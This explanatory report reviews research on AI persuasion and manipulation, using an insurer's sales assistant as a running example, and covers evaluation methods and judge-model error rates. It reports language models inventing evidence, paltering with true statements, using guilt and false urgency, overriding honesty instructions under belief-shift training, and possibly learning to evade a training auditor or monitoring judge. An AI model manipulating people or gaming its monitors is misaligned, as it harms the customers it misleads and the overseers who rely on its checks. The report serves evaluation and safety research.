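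The auditor counts only specific, checkable inventions, so it might miss vaguer ones. An assistant under the same rule could replace "68% of homes in your street claimed last year" with "many of your neighbours have needed this cover". The new sentence has no more basis than the old one, but the auditor probably wouldn't count it. Appeals to guilt and time pressure also carry no penalty, because the taxonomy classes them as aligned.

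Some evidence suggests the improvement is real. The doctoral students who checked the auditor's verdicts mostly agreed with them, and their check included prosecutors trained with the penalty, though only for 100 of the 200 steps.

The team also printed part of a penalised prosecutor's argument in the case of the sailor's stolen clothes. The prosecutor relied on the clothes under the bed, the locked room and the defendants' false denials, this time without a handwritten confession or surveillance video. The juror's probability of guilt still reached 0.82 after two rounds.

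A second auditor not used in training would help show whether the model had become less manipulative or had only learned to evade the first auditor. The second auditor would need to miss different things from the first, and another model given the same written rules might miss the same ones.

### What honesty costs

An insurer will want to know how many sales it would lose by making its assistant honest. The courtroom results overstate the loss in one respect, because some of the lost persuasion depended on invented evidence, and a prosecutor with a weak case ought to win less often without it. It would be more useful to compare how much persuasiveness a model loses by being honest when its conclusion is sound and when it is unsound.

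Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, measured both in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a language model instructed to argue either for or against it. The researchers' automated fact-check classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

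The first three experiments used GPT-4o. The first used a version with almost all safeguards removed, and the second used the standard version. In the third, the researchers told the standard version to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" and to aim for accuracy as well as persuasion.

| GPT-4o version | Change when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
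|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |

Without the instruction, the model could raise belief in a conspiracy theory about as much, on average, as it could lower it, although very large changes of mind were more common when it argued against the theory. People also rated the arguments for the conspiracy theories as stronger and more informative.

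The accuracy instruction reduced the standard model's ability to promote conspiracies by about 60%, but did not significantly reduce its ability to argue against them. In this setting, requiring accuracy made the model less persuasive mainly when the conclusion was false.

Part of the fall came from non-compliance. In about 15% of conversations, the model failed to argue for the theory, often because it began giving accurate information and ended up arguing the other side. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. In the rest, the model argued for the theory but had only 64% of its earlier effect. Costello and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to non-compliance, but judging by these figures, weaker arguments appear to have contributed about as much.

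Their fourth experiment gave four newer models explicit permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in the conspiracy theories by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory or refused, and belief fell by 14 points. Of its claims, 3.6% were false, compared with 41% to 89% for the others. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists such instructions, though the experiment doesn't show which part of GPT-5.2's training was responsible.

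The insurer can't assume that adding an instruction to its prompt will be enough. Costello and colleagues tested finished models, with no reward pushing them to ignore the instruction. The courtroom prosecutors were also told to be honest, but training on belief shift overrode that instruction. In Abdulhai and colleagues' comparison, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model told to be truthful had the worst misalignment score, 0.75. GPT-4o may also have had an easier task, because its training data probably covered well-known conspiracy theories. An assistant that has never seen the renewal terms can't describe them accurately just because it is told to.

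### True statements that mislead

Even with the accuracy instruction, the model raised belief in theories that were mostly false, and it could do so without making many false claims. In the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims in each of Costello and colleagues' first three experiments, arguing for the theory still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points, respectively. They had not planned this analysis, but it fits the observation that most of the model's claims were accurate in all three experiments.

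Paltering is using true statements to create a false impression. A model can palter by stressing suggestive facts, leaving out context, or placing two facts side by side so that the reader infers a connection. Costello and colleagues distinguish the local truth of each claim from the global truth of the conclusion. A penalty on false claims covers only local truth, so it gives a model that lacks better arguments an incentive to palter.

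The penalised prosecutor's argument about the sailor's clothes contains a possible example. According to the evidence list, Ackerman's wife testified that she had carried the bag into the front room and put it on her own bed. Her testimony counts against the claim that Gutteridge hid the clothes, and the printed argument doesn't mention it. The auditor has no rule against such an omission, nor would it have one against leaving out the insurer's £150 excess.

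A reward for accurate beliefs can discourage this, provided that somebody lists the facts a customer needs. The insurer is a poor choice to write that list because it has the least reason to include facts that would reduce its sales. A list is also less useful when the disagreement isn't about facts. Two customers can understand the terms perfectly and reasonably disagree about whether the cover is worth £4 a month. The facts don't settle which way the assistant should persuade them, and an appeal to fear could put unfair pressure on either customer even if everything in it were true.

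One way around this is to measure persuasion later. The insurer could show the customer an independent summary of the price, limits, exclusions and excess after the conversation, and reward the assistant only if she still wanted the cover:

R = (wish to buy after the summary) − (wish to buy before the conversation).

This is close to Akbulut and colleagues' idea that rational persuasion survives scrutiny. None of the training experiments above used such a reward, but the conspiracy study suggests what its effect might be. In the first experiment, after GPT-4o had argued for a conspiracy theory, it corrected the false claims in another conversation. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. A reward based on belief immediately after the first conversation would have rewarded the model for a gain of 13.6 points, while one based on belief after the correction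 would have penalised it for a loss.

The correction also came from a persuasive model, so part of the fall may be due to that model's skill rather than the facts. It also addressed false statements, whereas paltering misleads with true ones, so there would be nothing false to correct. The insurer's summary would have to supply what the assistant left out, and customers would have to read it.

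## How can an evaluation tell manipulation from honest persuasion?

An insurer that penalised false statements during training still has to test whether the assistant manipulates customers. Sales figures aren't enough to tell, because an assistant that explains the cover well also sells more of it. A count of manipulative tactics isn't enough either, because customers may ignore them.

Evaluators need to measure propensity (how often a model manipulates) separately from efficacy (how much that manipulation changes people's beliefs or behavior). Suppose an insurer compares two sales assistants. The first manipulates 30% of its customers, and each attempt makes a sale 2 percentage points more likely. The second manipulates 5%, and each attempt makes a sale 12 points more likely. Both gain 0.6 sales per 100 customers from manipulation (30 × 0.02 and 5 × 0.12). The first targets six times as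 many people, but the second is much more dangerous to each person it targets. With only the sales figures, the insurer couldn't distinguish the two assistants from each other or from one that earned the extra sales honestly.

### Google DeepMind's experiments in three countries

Akbulut and colleagues measured both quantities in nine experiments with 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each country had one experiment on public policy, one on investing and one on health supplements. The model was Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

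Participants first placed their view on a scale from 0 to 100. About a third of them then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The rest chatted with the model for at least five exchanges. The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy or steering money into the riskier of two funds. In half of these chats, the researchers told the model to use particular manipulative tactics ("explicit steering"). In the other half, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant ("non-explicit steering").

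Afterwards, participants gave their view again and made two decisions. One was whether to make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to speak to a financial adviser. The other was what to do with their bonus for taking part, which they could donate to a campaign group, stake on their chosen investment or trade for a trial of a supplement. The campaign groups, funds and supplements were made up.

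The table shows which differences were statistically significant. A "stronger view" means someone who was neutral or already leaned toward the model's position moved further toward it. A "reversed view" means someone who opposed that position crossed the midpoint of the scale.

| Subject | Stronger view | Reversed view | Commitment in principle | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | No difference |
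| Investing | Explicit beat non-explicit; both beat the cards | Both chats beat the cards | No difference | Both chats beat the cards |
| Health | Non-explicit did worse than the cards | Explicit beat the other two | No difference | No difference |

To measure propensity, a judge model checked every reply in the policy chats for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning a group, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency or scarcity. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering.

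The second figure is more relevant to an ordinary business, which would give its assistant a sales target but not a list of manipulative tactics. It also understates how many people encounter a tactic. If each reply independently had an 8.8% chance of containing one, 37% of five-reply conversations would contain at least one (1 − 0.912⁵). The true share is probably lower, because tactics are likely to cluster in certain conversations.

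Explicit steering more than tripled the rate of manipulative replies about policy but produced no detectable gain on any of the four policy outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model manipulates does not consistently predict how well the manipulation works, which is a weaker claim than saying the two are unrelated. Explicit steering did have an advantage on one investing outcome and one health outcome, but the team had validated its judge only on policy conversations and didn't count manipulative tactics in the investing and health ones.

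Participants were less likely to change their beliefs or behaviour in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt, but more likely to change their beliefs when the model maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These correlations don't establish that guilt backfires, because a model might appeal to guilt only after a participant has resisted. The team also didn't correct for the number of correlations it examined.

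Two other experiments fit the main finding. *To Manipulate or Not* (Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil, 2026) ran 480 debates between language models about the cause of climate change and found that adding an instruction to manipulate had no consistent effect on influence. In a 2025 experiment with human participants, Sabour and colleagues found that a model given only a hidden aim moved people towards harmful choices almost as effectively as one also given explicit psychological strategies.

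The DeepMind experiments can't show how much of the change came from manipulation, because they had no honest persuader for comparison. Both versions of the model had a hidden goal, and a chat differs from a set of cards in many ways that aren't manipulative, such as letting people ask questions. The choice of cards also affected the results. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive, which may partly explain why the model seemed weakest on health.

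Results from one country may also not hold in another. Of 24 comparisons between India and another country, 22 showed a significant difference, whereas most comparisons between the United Kingdom and the United States did not.

### Advice with a hidden aim

If tactics predicted belief change, an evaluator could scan the text instead of recruiting participants. Shen and colleagues tested this with 1,035 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, who asked GPT-4o for everyday advice. For example, a participant might ask whether to start investing and, before and after the chat, rate the statement that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments. The model had a harmful hidden aim, a benign one or none, and in some conditions it also had a profile of the participant.

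Ratings moved by an average of about 16 points out of 100, in one direction or the other. The researchers then scored every conversation with prompts from four existing frameworks for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. Eight of the nine resulting scores had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04 with the size of the shift. The ninth, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14.

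The outcome measure may explain some of this weakness. It records the size of a shift but not its direction, so a participant who moved away from the advice counts the same as one who accepted it. People also rarely put a slider in exactly the same place twice, so some of the shifts may be noise. And GPT-4o produced both the conversations and the scores, so it may have missed its own tactics. Even so, correlations this close to zero are a strong reason not to use a tactic detector as a measure of influence.

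Shen and colleagues also asked four models to predict each participant's final rating from the conversation and the initial rating. The predicted and actual shifts had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46. But the best model's predictions were off by about 14 points on average, compared with about 16 for predicting that nobody's rating would change. The insurer would therefore need to recruit people rather than rely on a model's predictions.

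### Automated tests that disagree

Recruiting people is slow, so researchers have built many automated tests in which a simulated person or a judge model decides how persuasive a model is. In October 2026, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published tests on the same fifteen models and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's ranks on two tests. Identical rankings give 1, and unrelated ones give about 0.

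One test gave unstable results, so the main analysis uses the other eight. Their average correlation was 0.25. Correcting for random noise raised it only to 0.29, so the tests appear to measure different things. Across all nine tests, seven different models ranked first. The tests gave similar results mostly for the weaker models. Among the five most advanced, the average correlation was 0.00.

Refusals explain part of the disagreement. A model that refuses to play a con artist scores zero, as if it had tried and failed. When the researchers excluded refusals and empty replies, the average correlation rose from 0.25 to 0.34. Most of the change came from a few cases, such as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 refusing every round of a game about tricking someone into saying a secret word.

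Some refusals are harder to spot. One test asks a model to write a paragraph defending a false fact. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the fact instead. When it did defend the falsehood, the simulated reader accepted it 91% of the time, against a median of 63% across models. A test score is roughly

score = (share of attempts the model makes) × (success rate when it tries).

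If corrections persuade nobody, GPT-5.6 Sol would score about 0.36 × 91%, or 33%. A model that declined 12% of the time and had the median success rate would score 0.88 × 63%, or 55%. GPT-5.6 Sol would therefore look safer, even though it deceives more successfully when it doesn't decline. Its lower score is reassuring if it will decline in the same way after release, but not if somebody finds a way around its refusals.

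The same two factors help explain why scores for rational persuasion tend to rise with general capability, while scores on most manipulation tests don't. Dementaviciute and colleagues measured capability with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of instruction following.

| What the model has to do | Type of task | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Win support for an opinion | Rational | 0.90 |
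| Justify choosing one argument over another | Rational | 0.65 |
| Persuade someone to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Make a text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
| Win agreement to a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| Trick someone into saying a secret word | Manipulative | 0.58 |
| Con someone out of money | Manipulative | −0.04 |
| Defend a false fact | Manipulative | −0.57 |

Models rarely refuse the rational tasks, so those scores mostly reflect ability, which grows with general capability. Some of the most capable models refuse the manipulative tasks, which lowers their scores. The false-fact test supports this explanation, because when the researchers counted only the paragraphs that defended the falsehood, the models' ranking followed capability.

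The division into two types is tentative. It was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the 18 ways they tried to group the tests. The harmless-request test also may not belong in the rational group, since its prompt offers the model fifteen manipulative strategies. Every test that needed a simulated person used the same small model, and real people might have responded differently.

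Rankings also fail to carry over between tasks when researchers design all the tasks themselves. In June 2026, Zaman and colleagues ranked six models by how much they manipulated in five settings: bargaining, debating, sharing a common fund, selling and sitting on a committee. The model that manipulated most in debates manipulated least when selling. The average correlation between settings was 0.055, and four of the ten pairs of settings had negative correlations.

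A correlation based on six models is very imprecise, and the settings did not all measure the same thing. The sales score measures propensity by counting misleading and false answers, while the debate score measures efficacy by how far jurors' beliefs moved. Some of the disagreement may therefore reflect the known gap between propensity and efficacy. The insurer can still conclude that a model's good record in someone else's bargaining game is weak evidence of how it will sell home insurance.

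Zaman and colleagues also varied the models' instructions, their incentives and the difficulty of the task. In the sales task, difficulty depended on product quality, and difficulty affected the rate of misleading answers more than three times as much as either of the other factors. An insurer that tests its assistant only on selling good cover to customers who need it is therefore likely to miss misleading answers. Its tests should also include customers for whom the honest answer is that they don't need the cover.

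### A complete evaluation, in order

None of these studies covers everything the insurer needs, but it can combine their methods. Ethics rules limit what it can try on real customers, so it would use recruited participants with small sums of money at stake.

An evaluation would start with a fixed list of every fact the assistant may use and every fact a customer needs, including the £4 price, the £5,000 limit, the £150 excess and the absence of any deadline. In Zaman and colleagues' sales task, the record keeps true features apart from marketing claims and known defects, so a slogan doesn't count as a fact. Evaluators can check the assistant's text against the list, but the list can't settle claims on matters it doesn't cover, such as "most of our customers find this reassuring", which might happen to be true.

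Evaluators then check each claim in each reply against the list. This catches the false midnight deadline and the invented figure of 68% of homes, however well the assistant phrases them. To catch omissions, evaluators also have to go through the facts a customer needs and note which ones never came up. Neither check catches pressure that involves no factual claim, or true statements used to mislead.

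Labelling tactics comes after the claim check because the labeller needs its results to tell false urgency from a real deadline. Labelling catches guilt trips, appeals to fear and pressure to conform. It misses any tactic that isn't in the instructions, and it doesn't measure whether a tactic worked. The conversations should involve real people where possible, since Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated participants.

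The fourth step is to measure what participants believe and do. The questions should cover specific facts, such as whether the price ends tonight, because both honest and dishonest persuasion can make participants want the cover. A decision that requires participants to give something up is a useful check on their stated beliefs. In the DeepMind policy experiments, chatting with the model changed people's views but had no detectable effect on their donations. Simulated listeners are even less consistent. In Siahkamari and colleagues' debates, a model's stated opinion matched the position implied by its replies only about a third of the time.

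This step detects influence that nobody thought to label, but it doesn't show why people changed their minds. It also doesn't show how long the change lasts unless the insurer contacts them again. Shen and colleagues, for example, couldn't measure this because they took their final ratings right after the chat.

Participants then learn what the assistant did and answer again. This resembles rewarding an assistant only for sales that customers still want after reading an independent summary, but here the insurer also reveals the assistant's goal and corrects its false claims. If someone still wants the cover, the manipulation probably didn't affect that decision. Studies that involve deception already debrief their participants, so repeating the questions would take little extra work.

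Disclosure has effects of its own, though. Some people will reject cover they need because they resent the attempt to influence them, and others will stick to a bad choice to avoid looking foolish. Some may give the answer they think the researchers want.

An evaluation can compare the tested assistant with an honest persuader that has the same goal and evidence and writes replies of similar length. Staff check each of the honest persuader's replies before the participant sees it, and its participants learn afterwards that it was trying to sell to them. The comparison shows how much the tested assistant gained beyond what the honest one did, although a difference in writing quality could account for part of the gap.

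The main reason to measure fluency is to check whether style explains the difference in sales between the two persuaders. If they write equally well, it probably doesn't. Fluency should be reported separately because smoother writing could hide an increase in false claims if the insurer averaged fluency into an overall score.

Suppose the evaluation gave these (invented) results, and 40% of each group had wanted the cover at the start.

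| | Honest persuader | Tested assistant |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per conversation | 0 | 0.4 |
| Replies with a manipulative tactic | 0% | 9% |
| Want the cover after the chat | 52% | 60% |
| Want the cover after disclosure | 51% | 45% |
| Fluency (1–5) | 4.6 | 4.7 |

The tested assistant appears more persuasive than the honest persuader until the participants learn what it did. Its gain then falls from 20 points to 5, while the honest persuader's falls only from 12 to 11. The fluency scores barely reflect this difference.

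The insurer would need about 600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap between 52% and 60% at the usual 5% significance level. Because the experiment needs so many people, the insurer could save it for major releases and run the claim and tactic checks after every update to the assistant.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Checking and labelling thousands of replies usually requires a judge model, and even a fairly accurate judge can be misleading when manipulation is rare. Suppose that 9% of the assistant's replies are manipulative. The judge flags 80% of those (its sensitivity) and correctly passes 95% of the honest ones (its specificity). On average, 1,000 replies would divide like this:

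| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Honest | 45.5 | 864.5 | 910 |
| Total | 117.5 | 882.5 | 1,000 |

Only 72 of the 117.5 flagged replies, or about 61%, are manipulative. The judge flags 5% of honest replies, but there are ten times as many honest replies as manipulative ones. If 30% of all replies were manipulative, about 87% of the replies the same judge flagged would be manipulative.

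These errors also distort comparisons between versions. Suppose retraining cuts the true rate from 9% to 3%. The share of flagged replies falls from 11.75% to 7.25%, so a reduction of two-thirds looks like one of about 38%. An evaluator who knows the judge's error rates can correct for this with

true rate = (flagged rate − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

For the first version, this gives (0.1175 − 0.05) / 0.75, or 9%. The correction applies only to the average, so before anyone acts on the flagged replies, staff still have to read them to find out which are honest. They should also read a random sample of the passed replies, though they would need to read about 49 to find one manipulative reply that the judge missed. The error rates have to come from replies like the ones under test. If training has taught the assistant to avoid being flagged by this judge, the judge's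 sensitivity will have fallen, and the formula will give too low a rate.

Using several labels makes false alarms more common. If a judge had eight labels, each with an independent 5% chance of being wrongly applied, 34% of honest replies would get at least one (1 − 0.95⁸). Akbulut and colleagues' judge must have done much better than that, since it flagged only 8.8% of replies under non-explicit steering. But even a 1% error rate per label would produce false alarms on nearly 8% of honest replies.

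A judge's agreement with people depends heavily on which examples they both rate. Akbulut and colleagues first tested their judge on clear examples labelled by outside experts, and it was right 94.8% of the time. They then built a harder set from replies that an earlier version of the judge had flagged. This set had no obviously innocent replies, and accuracy fell to 57.3%. Borderline cases are common among flagged replies, so the first figure would be a poor guide to how many of them deserve the label.

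Agreement is also moderate on a different task, judging persuasiveness. Dementaviciute and colleagues compared their judge with 211 human verdicts on which of two justifications was more persuasive. The judge agreed with 77% of them (Cohen's κ = 0.62), while the original study's judge reached a κ of 0.46 on the same verdicts.

A developer should decide how much agreement is enough before seeing the results. Zaman and colleagues set a minimum of 85% in advance for a program that sorted committee members' remarks by which candidate they favoured, and dropped the program when it reached 76.9%.

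### Manipulation in developers' safety frameworks

Google DeepMind already reports manipulation tests when it releases a model. Akbulut and colleagues' study expands on results published in Gemini 3 Pro's model card and in a report under the Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks from its models. The study added the propensity rates. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI also refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas in their model documentation. Two of the manipulative tests in the October 2026 comparison come from OpenAI's 2024 report on its o1 model. In Europe, a voluntary code of practice commits companies with the most capable models to assessing harmful manipulation as a systemic risk.

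The effect of such a commitment depends on what the company measures. If the concern is what a model could do once someone has bypassed its safeguards, refusals should not lower the score, and the company can test a version from before the final safety training. If the concern is how the released model will treat customers, refusals should count, and propensity matters as much as efficacy. Dementaviciute and colleagues advise regulators to ask which tasks a company used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals. Otherwise, a company could choose a test on which its model happens to look safe, because the rankings of the most advanced models showed no overall agreement across tests.
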